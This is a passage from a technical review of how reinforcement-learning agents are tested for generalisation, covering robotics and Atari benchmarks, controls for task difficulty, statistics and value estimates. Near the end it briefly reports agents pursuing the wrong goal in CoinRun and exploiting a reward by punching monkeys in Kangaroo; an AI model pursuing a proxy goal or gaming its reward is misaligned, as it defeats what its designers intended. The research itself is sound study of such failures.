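M2TD3 did best in the worst case and domain randomisation did best on average, which is what each method optimises. RARL improved on TD3 in the worst case but was worse on average, and NR-MDP was worse than TD3 on both measures. RARL and NR-MDP train with an adversary that disturbs a standard robot, whereas M2TD3 and domain randomisation were trained on the same masses and friction used in the test.

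TD3 came behind both M2TD3 and domain randomisation. But the plain algorithms that did well in Packer and colleagues' 2018 study had trained on random parameters, so their equivalent here is domain randomisation, which adds only varied training episodes to TD3. Domain randomisation beat three methods designed for robustness on average performance, in line with the 2018 ranking. In the worst case it lost to M2TD3, a comparison that Packer and colleagues never made because their scores were all averages over many draws.

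The worst-case result is less certain than it looks in the table, because the spread was at least as large as the scores (0.52 ± 1.16 for domain randomisation and 1.0 ± 1.01 for M2TD3). On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation scored slightly higher than M2TD3 even in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah stays balanced whatever its mass or friction, so training for the worst case gains little.

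Theory offers some support for the result on averages. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies a much simpler setting, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and a designer estimates that function from N measurements. With a suitable randomisation distribution, the excess cost of domain randomisation shrinks at the best possible rate as N grows. The best known bound on the excess cost of robust control, which prepares for the worst case, also shrinks in proportion to 1/N but is larger. The paper conjectures that this gap comes from robust control's caution, not from a weakness in the proof.

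### Broader benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a much larger collection of more than 60 tasks, including some with robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. A tester can disturb what the agent observes, the reward it receives, the actions it takes or the environment itself. The tester can change environment properties such as gravity, wind, friction and the lengths of a robot's body parts, either at every step, once per episode or only after training.

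The published experiments do not show whether plain or specialised methods do better under changed dynamics. Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC only with noise in the observations, actions or rewards, and tested only the specialised methods with changed dynamics. One of these, occupancy-matching policy optimisation (OMPO), did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied on Ant, or when Hopper's torso and foot changed length, than under stable conditions. The dynamics also changed during training, so the drop in performance may be due more to a harder learning problem than to a failure to generalise.

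*RobustRLlib* (2026) collects RARL, domain randomisation and newer methods in one library. It runs RARL with both PPO and TRPO, and domain randomisation with both PPO and SAC. Running a method with more than one algorithm is useful because EPOpt's success in 2018 depended heavily on the algorithm it was paired with. The effects of method and algorithm could still be confused, since the library also adapts to PPO a method designed for algorithms that learn action values.

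The choice of underlying algorithm may matter less for domain randomisation. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared families of algorithms at several widths of randomisation, and no family had a systematic advantage. Randomising within a narrow range around the normal values often improved performance in slightly altered environments, but widening the range could undo some of the gain.

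### Hidden rules and failing tools

In all the robot tests, changing a parameter alters how far or how fast things move, but pushing harder still has broadly the same effect. In *TAPE* (2026), Pan changed the dynamics more radically. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each on or off. At every step, the agent flips one cell, and then every cell updates according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule sets the middle cell's next value for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The agent must switch off every cell without being told the rule.

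Pan trained agents on some rules and tested them on 30 others. Every method did worse on the new rules, and none did well even on the training rules.

| Method | Success on training rules | Success on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| DQN with inference of the rule | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment | 6.2% | 3.6% |

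Inferring the rule did not improve DQN, and domain randomisation did not improve PPO. Two other versions of DQN, one of them trained on rows with cells flipped or shifted, did slightly better than plain DQN, succeeding about 8% of the time on the training rules and 5.6% on the new ones. The PPO result is unsurprising because all the agents met a new rule in every training episode, so plain PPO was already training on varied dynamics. Plain DQN and PPO also saw only the current row and the time. The same row may require different moves under different rules, so more training could not overcome this limitation.

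A program that kept track of which rules fitted the changes it had seen did much better, succeeding in 27% of episodes on the training rules and 20% on the new ones. It also beat a planner that knew the true rule but looked only a limited number of moves ahead, which had a 19% success rate. However, Pan gave the program a list of candidate rules, which the learning agents did not have. The result shows that inferring hidden dynamics can improve performance, and that these learning agents did not manage to infer them.

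The TAPE results call for some caution. Of the 30 new rules, 22 produce chaotic patterns, so the new rules may be harder to control than the old ones. Oddly, the published average share of wrong cells at the end of an episode is also always exactly one minus the success rate, which is possible only if every failed episode ended with all 32 cells wrong. An independent replication would be more useful than further analysis of these numbers.

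Language models that complete tasks by calling other software also face changes in dynamics, because a call that normally works may return an error. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning, once in clean conditions and once with several kinds of disturbance that did not include such errors. Training with disturbances still reduced the performance lost to errors by 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%. Across six kinds of temporary error, failed attempts fell from 808 to 702.

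The proposed explanation is that the model had become more persistent and tried again after an error. The breakdown of failures fits this. Failures from leaving out a necessary call fell from about 380 to 240, while failures from a wrong call rose from about 430 to 460. Repeating a call is useful when an error is temporary, but it would not have helped if the software had permanently changed how it responds.

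## Has the agent failed to generalise, or is the test harder?

Pan's agents did worse under new cell rules, but most of those rules produce chaotic patterns, so the cells may have been harder to switch off. The same objection applies to almost every test of generalisation. A low score from a new start state or under new dynamics may mean that the agent cannot apply what it learned, or that no player could have scored much more. Witty and colleagues accept that an agent's reward from a state can depend on how difficult that state is, and they added a control for this to their Amidar study.

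A change can make a task harder by leaving less reward to collect, which limits every agent. For example, an agent that takes over a timed game halfway through can win only the remaining points. A change can also make a task slower to learn without reducing the available reward, which limits only agents that have to learn the task from scratch. A robot with a heavy torso might be able to walk as far as a light one but need twice as much training.

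### Four controls

Researchers use four kinds of comparison to separate a failure to generalise from a harder task.

| Control | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist, which is an agent trained on the altered condition | The same learning method can do well there with practice | The specialist may fail to learn |
| A reference agent that goes on to succeed from the same state | Success from that state is possible | The state may suit the reference agent's own habits |
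| Human players | Someone who did not practise the altered version can cope with it | People know things that the agent has had no chance to learn |
| A change that makes the task easier | The usual score is still within reach | The change may not be as easy as it looks |

If people do well in the altered condition but a specialist trained in it does badly, the task is possible but the learning method has trouble with it. If an agent trained in the usual condition also does badly there, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is the change or a general weakness of the method.

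Lan and colleagues' filter for controllable states is a reference-agent control. It shows that success is possible, but not that another agent could reasonably be expected to succeed. If one robot had learned to travel by somersaults, a second robot might be unable to land from mid-somersault, however well it generalised from its own way of moving.

Success by a different learning method can also help distinguish a failure to generalise from a harder test. Witty and colleagues cite schema networks, which Kansky and colleagues published in 2017, as evidence that a learned policy can extrapolate well under conditions similar to theirs. When Witty and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had shown the same for deep reinforcement learning from raw pixels.

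### Correcting a score for difficulty

A tester who has a specialist can estimate how much of the attainable score an agent reached. Let A be the agent's score in the altered condition, S the specialist's score there, and R the score of random play there. Then

share of the attainable score = (A − R) / (S − R).

In an invented example, an agent scores 100 in the default condition and 30 in the altered one, where a specialist scores 60 and random play scores 10. The agent kept 30/100, or 30%, of its raw score, and achieved (30 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 40%, of the specialist's gain over random play. Since the specialist's score shows that at least 60 points are attainable, difficulty can explain at most 40 of the 70 points the agent lost. At least 30 are due to a failure to generalise.

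The correction can also lower the share. If random play scored 25 in the altered condition, the agent's share would be 5/35, or 14%, because most of its 30 points would require no skill. The tester has to measure random play in the altered condition, since the change may affect a random player too.

A specialist's score is only a lower limit on the best possible score. If the best possible score in the example were 90, the agent's true share would be 20/80, or 25%, instead of 40%. Apart from measurement error, the formula can therefore overstate the share of an agent that beats random play, but not understate it. This makes a low share good evidence that the agent has failed to generalise, but a high share may only be due to a poor specialist.

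Small errors in S change the share a lot when S is close to R. A specialist score of 50 would give a share of 50%, a score of 70 would give 33%, and a score of 12 would give a meaningless 1,000%. It is therefore better to publish all the scores, not only the ratio.

The share also doesn't measure how well the agent plays in the default condition. The agent is its own specialist there, so it gets 100% even if it plays badly.

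### The specialists in Amidar

Witty and colleagues trained one specialist, which they call a benchmark agent, for each of the five ways they edited the board. The table gives each specialist's average reward on its own kind of board, as a percentage of the baseline agent's reward in the ordinary game.

| Edit | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|
| Segment added | 94% |
| Player moved | 90% |
| Segments filled | 77% |
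| Enemy shifted | 74% |
| Enemies removed | 14% |

Four of the specialists lost no more than about a quarter of the usual reward, so difficulty cannot explain the worst failures. When one segment was already filled, the baseline agent lost about 90% of its usual reward. The specialist for filled segments lost 23% of that reward, even though it faced boards with up to four filled segments. The harder board can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the baseline agent's loss.

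With enemies removed, a player who repeated the baseline agent's moves from the ordinary game would still earn at least the usual reward. The attainable reward is therefore at least 100%, so the specialist scored 14% because it failed to learn the game it trained on, not because the game is harder.

Witty and colleagues do not explain this result. They describe only one agent for each edit, so the result may come from an unlucky training run. Leaving random play aside, if a tester took 14% of the usual reward as the attainable score, an agent that earned 28% would appear to reach 200% of what was possible.

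The remedy is to use the best score that any policy is known to reach in the altered condition. This score may come from the specialist, another agent, a person, or an argument like the one about repeating the usual moves. When enemies are removed, that argument gives a score of 100%, so the specialist's failure no longer matters.

### Game modes

Many Atari cartridges offered several versions of a game, which players chose with switches on the console. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used these versions to test whether an agent trained in the default version could play the others. The Arcade Learning Environment supports 414 combinations of mode and difficulty setting across 48 games, an average of 8.6 per game.

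The original designers made the modes decades ago to entertain people, so a researcher cannot design one to make an agent fail. But a single mode often changes several things at once. Mode 1 of Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, adds buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and speeds up all the traffic. If an agent fails there, the tester cannot tell which of these changes caused the failure. An editable game like Intervenidar would allow the tester to find out.

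Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default version of four games and then ran it for 100 episodes in each of nine other versions. They also trained specialists from scratch in each version for the same number of frames. The table shows average scores over five training runs.

| Version | What is different | Trained in the default version | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
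| Freeway, mode 1 | More and faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | The same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | Vehicles can switch between two speeds | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero, mode 1 | The game begins at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Hero, mode 2 | The game begins at a later level still | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks are invisible except for a flash when the ball hits one | 43 | 68 |
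| Space Invaders, mode 1 | The shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | The same, with a wider ship | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | Aliens are hard to see until a shot hits them | 179 | 518 |

The clearest results come from Space Invaders. In Machado and colleagues' experiment with sticky actions, DQN scored 687 on the default game after 50 million frames. Agents trained on a version with moving shields scored at least as high on that version, as did agents trained on a version with moving shields and a wider ship, so neither version seems harder for DQN to learn. Yet agents trained on the default game got only 34% of the score of agents trained on the first version, and 20% on the second. Subtracting the score of random play from both agents' scores would make these percentages even lower.

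Freeway's mode 4 is similar. The specialists scored 29.9, close to the 31.6 that Machado and colleagues reported for DQN in the default game, but agents trained on the default game made only about half as many crossings in mode 4.

In Breakout, the agents kept 64% of the specialists' score, the highest share in the table, but this doesn't necessarily show that they generalised well. A player can keep the ball in play without seeing the bricks, so the best possible score may be much the same as in the ordinary game. However, a learner that cannot see the bricks has less information to learn from, which may have lowered the specialists' scores and so raised the agents' share.

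Farebrother and colleagues describe the specialists' scores as, in theory, an upper bound on what DQN can achieve in each version. The two Freeway results in mode 1 show how loose that bound can be in practice. At difficulty 1, the specialists scored nothing, slightly less than the agents that had never seen that version. Without the extra difficulty, the specialists averaged 4.8 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3. This could mean that one run scored more than 20 and the other four scored almost nothing. If so, a score of 20 was attainable, and the agents from the default game reached about 1% of it, compared with 4% of the specialists' average.

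The modes also change different parts of the problem. Farebrother and colleagues framed generalisation mainly as coping with changes in what the agent sees while the underlying dynamics stay similar. Invisible bricks fit this description, but faster traffic changes the dynamics, and the later levels of Hero change the start state.

### Making the game simpler

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool for altering the original Atari games, with 50 variations of 16 games. The tool overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. Some variations make a game harder and others make it simpler.

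By 2025 the tool had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues used it to test agents on simpler versions of the games they had learned. They argue that most robustness tests make the task harder, and people also do worse on harder tasks, so a drop in an agent's score is difficult to interpret. If the agent does worse when the task becomes easier, difficulty cannot explain the drop. They say that nobody had tested simplifications before, but Witty and colleagues had used boards with fewer enemies in 2018.

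They trained the agents with sticky actions and then tested them on 32 variations of 17 games. (The running text gives the number as 30, but the detailed results list 32.)

The agents' scores fell sharply on simplified games, across several algorithms and network designs. Delfosse and colleagues give the examples of crossing the road in Freeway when no cars are moving and hitting the ball in Pong when the opponent is easier to beat. The Freeway example is more striking because an agent that had learned the aim of the game would only have to keep walking.

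Delfosse and colleagues subtract the score of random play when they calculate how much a score has changed. In the invented example, if random play scored 10 in both versions, an agent that fell from 100 to 30 would keep (30 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 22%, of its advantage over random play. This calculation uses the agent's default score in place of the specialist's score in the earlier formula. The substitution is sound when a change makes the game easier, because at least 100 points should still be attainable. If the change makes the game harder, however, it would count the loss of points that no agent could have won as a failure to generalise.

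How to interpret the agent's score then depends on whether the altered game is easier. Removing half the aliens from a shooting game makes it safer, but it also removes the points for shooting them. Stopping the traffic in Freeway could make the game easier or harder, depending on where the cars stop. The chicken can move only up and down, so a car stopped in its path would block it permanently, while a car stopped at the edge of the screen would leave the road clear.

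Delfosse and colleagues checked the difficulty of their variations with human players. They analysed results from 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, across 15 games. Most people scored at least as well in the simplified versions as in the originals. This is good evidence that the changes did not make the games harder or remove many of the points, at least for people.

The study supports a weaker conclusion about how agents compare with people than the one in its title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. A person who sees an empty road in Freeway already knows what roads and cars are, while the agent knows only what it learned from playing the game. People also keep learning while they play a new version, whereas the tester freezes the agent's network. The human scores are therefore more useful as evidence that the altered games are playable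 than as a like-for-like comparison of intelligence. The study also had few players per game, fewer than nine on average if each of the 128 people played only one.

Training specialists on the simplified games as well would show whether the same algorithms can easily learn these games, which we can't tell from the human scores. The specialist's failure in Amidar suggests that this is worth checking even when the answer seems obvious.

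The 32 variations are also only about a seventh of those available. The results show that such failures are common among the games tested, but not how often a randomly chosen simplification would cause one. The work appeared as a preprint and at two workshops in 2025.

A tester who edits memory can change the values that the game's program uses, but not the program itself. *JAXtari* (2026) instead rebuilds Atari-style games in JAX, a programming framework that runs quickly on graphics processors, so that a tester can edit the rules directly. However, a rebuilt game may differ from the original in unintended ways, which is why *Toybox* compared trained agents' scores in the original and rebuilt games.

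### Faults in the handover

An agent may also fail because of the way the tester puts it into the new state. Witty and colleagues' DQN receives the current screen and the three before it, because a single image does not show which way anything is moving. If a tester moves the player and starts the agent at once, the older screens may still show the player in its previous place, so it appears to have jumped across the board. If the tester instead fills all four places with copies of the new screen, every enemy appears to be standing still.

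A tester who takes a state from someone else's game can save the last three screens along with it. For an edited state, the tester can let the game run for a few frames before the agent takes over, as long as nothing important happens in those frames.

If an agent's network has a memory, that memory holds nothing about the episode when the agent takes over from a person. The tester can leave it empty or first feed the recorded screens through the network, so that the memory reflects the game so far. Both choices are defensible, but starting with an empty memory tests whether the agent can cope with missing information as well as an unfamiliar state.

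A sham handover can detect most of these faults. The tester saves a state from one of the agent's ordinary episodes, restores it by the same procedure used in the test, and lets the same agent continue. The agent should score about the same as it would have without the interruption. Lan and colleagues got their reference rates from this kind of check. Their robots fell at most 3.9% of the time when they continued from their own saved states, so the procedure itself cannot explain failure rates of 38% or 80%.

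A state can be valid, meaning that the game's rules define what happens next, and still be hopeless, for example when the player starts next to an enemy with no time to move away. Witty and colleagues avoided this by leaving a gap between the player and any enemy.

The player may die during the random actions taken before the test, and Witty and colleagues warn that the episode must not end before those actions are over. Leaving out episodes that end early biases the sample towards safer positions, so a tester should report how many were left out.

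They also warn that the test can be too easy. If two agents play alike, a swap between them may put the agent in states that it reaches anyway, where a high score is only repetition. In a deterministic game, the tester can check for this by comparing the new states with those from the agent's own episodes.

Time limits can create a false drop in score, as they did with human starts in Freeway. An agent that makes 30 crossings in a full game will make only 22 or 23 if it takes over when a quarter of the time has gone, even if it plays just as well. A fair comparison gives every player, including the specialist and the random player, the same amount of time from the same state. The tester could also restart the clock at the handover, but this changes the game if the agent can see the clock.

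### Counting agents, not episodes

Researchers can easily run a trained agent from thousands of states, but the results all share whatever was peculiar about that agent's training. They are therefore not independent evidence of how well the training method generalises. For that question, the sample size is the number of trained agents, so a test with five agents has a sample size of five, however many states it uses.

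Suppose that a method produces m agents and that the tester runs each from n states. Agents differ from one another with standard deviation σ_b, and scores for the same agent differ from state to state with standard deviation σ_w. If each agent starts from its own independent set of states, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)).

With five agents, 500 states for each, σ_b = 20 and σ_w = 50, the standard error is √(80 + 1) = 9. A tester who treated all 2,500 results as independent would calculate about 1.1 and be far too confident. Using ten times as many states would only reduce the standard error to about 8.9. Doubling the number of agents and halving the number of states for each would reduce it to 6.4 with the same amount of testing.

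The start states may not be independent either. Witty and colleagues took their 675 human starts from 75 sequences of play by four people, so states from the same sequence are related, as are sequences by the same player. Lan and colleagues had 50,000 test starts for each combination of algorithms, but only ten agents supplied the states and only ten were tested on them.

Calculating each agent's change in score before averaging helps show how consistent the change is across agents. If three agents score 80, 100 and 120 in the default condition and 40, 50 and 60 in the altered one, their scores vary widely, but every agent has lost exactly half. Comparing the two group averages as though they came from different agents would hide this consistency.

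In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured how much scores vary without any change to the game. They trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten random seeds for each combination, and had each agent play its game 100 times. The games had no sticky actions, so the variation came from other sources, such as randomness in the agents' choices.

Averages were often a poor summary of the results. In Breakout, PPO agents averaged 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but individual scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. In Q*bert, A2C agents averaged about 2,425, one of their least likely scores, because their games clustered around a higher and a lower value. After a change of start, an agent that moved from the higher cluster to the lower one would show the same fall in its average as one that played slightly worse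 in every game, although the causes would probably be quite different.

The source of the variation also differed between games. In some games, all ten agents had similar spreads of scores, so a tester who ran only a few episodes with each might mistake luck for a difference between agents. In Space Invaders, Clary and colleagues pooled the scores of all the agents and found two clusters.

They recommend playing many games with each agent and publishing the full distribution, because this takes far fewer resources than training more agents. This is good advice for describing a particular agent, but the formula above shows why more games cannot replace extra training runs when comparing methods.

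Clary and colleagues also warn about picking the best agent from several, since the winner's score is partly luck. This can produce a drop that looks like a failure to generalise. Suppose that ten agents all have a true average score of 100, and that the tester measures each with a standard error of 10. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 115 on average. If the tester then tests that agent from a new start that makes no difference to its performance, it will score about 100, an apparent loss of 13%. The tester can remove this error by running the chosen agent again in the default condition and using only the new score as the baseline.

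When a tester tries many changes and reports the one that did the most damage, some of that damage will be due to chance, and repeating the test with fresh episodes will usually show a smaller effect. Similarly, choosing the best of several specialists by their test scores makes the attainable score look too high.

Five training runs per method is still common. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trained each method with five seeds on 13 games before testing the agents on HackAtari's variations. A general pattern is more convincing when it is based on many games, but five runs leave a wide margin of error for any single game, particularly if one of them fails to learn.

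### A test protocol

A tester can deal with most of these problems by following a fixed order of work.

1. Write down what will change, whether the agent can see the change, and which states or parameter values the test will use. Do this before looking at any scores, and change one feature at a time where the simulator allows it.
2. Train several agents with different random seeds, ten if possible. Keep them all, including those that learned poorly.
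3. Run every agent again in the default condition to get a fresh score.
4. Check that the altered states are valid and that the agents do not already reach them. Record how many states the check removed.
5. Carry out a sham handover with each agent's own states. Fix the procedure if the scores fall.
6. From the same altered states, and with the same time remaining, run the agents, a random player and several specialists. Add people or reference agents if the specialists do badly.
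7. Take the best repeatable score from any of these players as the attainable score. Calculate each agent's share of it, and publish the underlying scores as well.
8. Show the results for each agent separately. To estimate the margin of error, resample whole agents, and whole source players or episodes where the states came from them.

The agents have failed to generalise if another player does well from the altered states and they do not. If every player does badly, the test is inconclusive until someone finds a policy that succeeds.

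## Why do the policies fail, and do their value estimates give warning?

If a policy does worse in new conditions and the task there is no harder, it has failed to generalise, but that doesn't show what it learned instead. It may have trained in too few states, or it may rely on a feature that happened to accompany the right action in training. The two problems often occur together, because an agent that visits few states rarely encounters any where the feature doesn't predict the right action.

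### Separate postures, separate states

Lan and colleagues watched their SAC agents control Humanoid, the simulated robot on which handovers failed most often. Each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in one fixed posture, but the posture differed between agents. An agent that takes over mid-run therefore has to bring the body into its own posture without falling. When SAC agents managed this after taking over from other SAC agents, their return over the next 500 steps averaged 2,733, compared with 2,743 for the agents they replaced, starting from the same states.

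To see how much the agents' states overlapped, Lan and colleagues recorded 200 episodes from each of six Humanoid agents, the best two from each of SAC, TD3 and PPO. They plotted a sample of 5,000 states with t-SNE, which reduces each state's many measurements to a point in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. The six agents' points formed almost separate groups, even for agents trained with the same algorithm.

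The plot is good evidence that a state's nearest neighbours usually come from the same agent. It does not show how different the agents' states are, because t-SNE does not preserve the distances between groups. If two agents ran almost identically but one always held its left arm slightly higher, their dots could separate cleanly. A more direct check would measure the distance from each handover state to the nearest of the test agent's own states in the original coordinates, and test whether falls become more common as that distance grows.

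Separation is also not enough to cause failure. Lan and colleagues found separation in all four robots, including Ant, whose agents rarely fell after a handover. An unfamiliar state is most dangerous when the agent cannot recover from a few wrong actions.

Another possibility is that the agents met a wider range of states early in training and then forgot them. SAC learns from a store of past steps, which normally held the latest million of the three million training steps. When Lan and colleagues kept all three million, the failure rate after a handover from other SAC agents fell only from 38.0% to 34.1% on Humanoid, and on Walker2d it rose from 26.9% to 41.3%. Keeping old experience therefore doesn't solve the problem. The early steps probably include few useful examples, since an untrained agent falls over long before it reaches the posture of a good runner.

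### A background colour that predicts the right move

Weltevrede and colleagues used a small cross-shaped grid to show how an agent with narrow experience can learn the wrong rule. The agent starts at one of the four ends of the cross and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting end and background colour. The test context has a white background, which never appears in training.

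The table labels the four colours A to D and pairs them with starting ends for illustration. The agent can also move between neighbouring ends, so it can reach all 16 combinations of colour and end. Only four of these lie on the shortest paths.

| Background | Top (move down) | Right (move left) | Bottom (move up) | Left (move right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shortest path | detour | detour | detour |
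| B | detour | shortest path | detour | detour |
| C | detour | detour | shortest path | detour |
| D | detour | detour | detour | shortest path |

Once an agent has solved the task and stopped exploring, it trains only on the four shortest-path states. A rule based on the agent's position and a rule based on the background colour both give the correct move in all four. Across all 16 states, the position rule is still always correct, but the colour rule is correct in only four and doesn't specify a move when the background is white.

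PPO agents trained in the usual way learned all four training contexts perfectly but failed to generalise to the white background. Agents that also trained on the other reachable states did much better, although they had not trained on white states either, since those are unreachable. The extra states helped by showing the same position against several colours.

Wider training makes a network more likely to learn the position rule but does not guarantee that it will. A large network could memorise the right move for each of the 16 combinations and still have no sound basis for choosing a move on white.

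Training on extra states can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate, even when its policy generalises better. If a DQN agent reaches a state while exploring but never follows its own policy from there, its value estimate for that state may be little better than a guess, and training passes the error back to the state before. Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's store of past steps in Four Rooms, the small maze. Performance in new mazes improved slightly, but the average error in the value estimates increased.

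### Reading the ball's position off the opponent's paddle

Weltevrede and colleagues built the false clue into their grid. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an unplanned one in Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. They designed agents whose decisions a person can follow. Each agent converts the screen into a list of objects, calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two of them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

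This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlated at 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

They tested the agents in two altered games. In one, the opponent played as usual but was invisible, and both the tree-based agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. In the other, the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Blüml and colleagues explain that the tool does this by repeatedly writing the opponent's previous height back into the console's memory while the ball is travelling towards the agent. They report that this change also lowers scores.

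The motionless opponent is the more informative test. An agent might fail against an invisible opponent because the picture looks strange. With a motionless opponent, every object stays on the screen and the only change is that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball's height, which should not make the ball any harder to return.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained tree-based agents with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent. They could also play the version with an invisible opponent, so the ball was enough to play well. The evidence for the shortcut is stronger in the tree-based agents because anyone can read their rules, whereas the shortcut in the deep networks is inferred from how they failed.

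### Why saliency maps did not reveal the shortcut

Saliency maps of the deep agents showed no sign of a problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player that watches the ball and aims it past the opponent.

One common way to make such a map is to blur a small part of the picture and measure how much the network's output changes. This shows which parts affect the output, but not how the network uses them. Two agents could have the same map even if one uses the opponent's paddle to aim a shot and the other uses it to locate the ball. Blurring also creates pictures that would never appear in the game, and the network's output for them may mean little.

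Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each impression from a map into a falsifiable prediction and testing it by editing the game itself. In Breakout, a map strongly highlighted a tunnel through the bricks. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position on the screen as well as its presence.

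In Amidar, enemies seemed to be highlighted more strongly when they were close to the player, as though the agent had learned to watch for danger. Atrey and colleagues checked 1,000 frames of ordinary play and found a correlation of −0.28 between distance and highlighting for one of the five enemies, which fits that impression. But when they moved the enemies closer and further away, that enemy's correlation was only −0.03, and none of the five correlations exceeded 0.07 in magnitude.

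Stopping the opponent in Pong is the same kind of test. The maps correctly indicated that the opponent's paddle mattered to the agent, but finding out why required changing the game.

### Losing a skill or pursuing the wrong goal

A robot that falls after a handover, or an Amidar player that stands still, has lost the ability to do its task. An agent can also keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example is from CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues report that when Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, the trained agents avoided it and headed for the end of the level.

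In 2025, Blüml and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence that training on varied levels does not prevent such failures. The levels differed in other ways, but all of them had the coin at the end, so the variety did not separate the two goals. The cross-shaped grid has the same problem if the agent sees only the shortest paths.

A tester cannot tell from a low score alone whether an agent has the wrong goal or has lost its skill. In CoinRun, the tester can also record how often the agent reaches the end of the level. If it gets there as often as before, its skill is intact and its goal is wrong, but if it now falls into pits on the way, it has lost some skill. This matters because a robot that falls over stops, while a capable agent with the wrong goal keeps pursuing that goal effectively.

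Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure "goal misalignment", but a simpler description is that the agent misjudges where the ball is. It misses the ball and achieves nothing else. The fall in score alone does not favour the alternative description, that the agent's real goal is to line up the two paddles.

A badly chosen reward can produce behaviour that looks like a failure to generalise. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo on the top floor, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learn to stay there and punch. They are doing what the reward encouraged in the game they trained on, so they have not failed to generalise.

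### Values that are too high

If an agent's value estimate dropped when the agent was about to fail, a designer could use the drop as a signal to hand control to a person. Witty and colleagues compared their DQN agent's estimates in Amidar with the returns it then received. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and roughly balanced around zero, but in off-policy and unreachable states the agent consistently overestimated its returns. The errors were largest in the conditions where the agent collected the least reward.

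Witty and colleagues take this last pattern as a sign that choosing good actions and estimating a state's value accurately are related. The pattern would appear even if the two were unrelated, because a network that gave every state the same high estimate would have its largest errors wherever the return was lowest. Their chart also divides each error by the reward collected in that condition, which exaggerates the pattern.

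The error cannot warn of a failure in any case, because a tester can calculate it only after the episode ends. To give warning, the value estimate itself would have to be noticeably lower before the agent fails.

### Lower Q-values before a fall

Lan and colleagues looked for such a drop in their SAC agents. At handover, they recorded the Q-value, which is the agent's estimated return for the action it would choose. They then sorted the states by whether the robot fell in the next 500 steps. The table shows average Q-values for states supplied by other SAC agents, with the agents' own states for comparison.

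| Robot | Robot fell | Robot stayed up | Agent's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 103 ± 136 | 305 ± 182 | 590 ± 21 |
| Walker2d | 298 ± 135 | 394 ± 112 | 522 ± 73 |
| Hopper | 337 ± 47 | 355 ± 29 | 363 ± 20 |

Q-values were lower before a fall on all three robots, but they overlapped widely with the values in other states. If the ± figures are the spread between states and the values roughly follow a bell curve, flagging Humanoid states with Q-values below 200 would catch about 76% of the falls, but would also flag about 28% of the states from which the agent would have stayed up. On Hopper the Q-value is hardly any use. Given two states, one of which led to a fall, picking the one with the lower Q-value would identify it only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

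The right Q-value threshold for the alarm also depends on which agent was previously in control. On Humanoid, the average Q-value was 145 in states that came from TD3 agents and led to a fall, but 140 in states that came from SA-PPO agents and did not.

Q-values are better at detecting unfamiliar states than at predicting falls. On Humanoid, an alarm for Q-values below 530, almost three standard deviations below the average for the agent's own states, would go off before nearly every fall. It would also go off in about nine out of ten states from which the agent recovered.

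### Discounted values and undiscounted returns

On Humanoid, the SAC agents that stayed up had an average Q-value of 305 and then earned a return of 2,733. The return is undiscounted and covers 500 steps, while the Q-value is discounted and covers all future steps, so the ninefold difference doesn't show that the agents underestimated their return.

If the robot earns a steady reward r per step, its return over 500 steps is 500r and its discounted value is r/(1 − γ), or 100r with the common setting γ = 0.99. A return of 2,733 therefore corresponds to a Q-value of about 547. The same calculation gives 567 for Walker2d and 374 for Hopper. These are close to the Q-values for the agents' own states, so 0.99 is a reasonable assumption. The match can only be approximate, because SAC's Q-values also include its bonus for varied actions.

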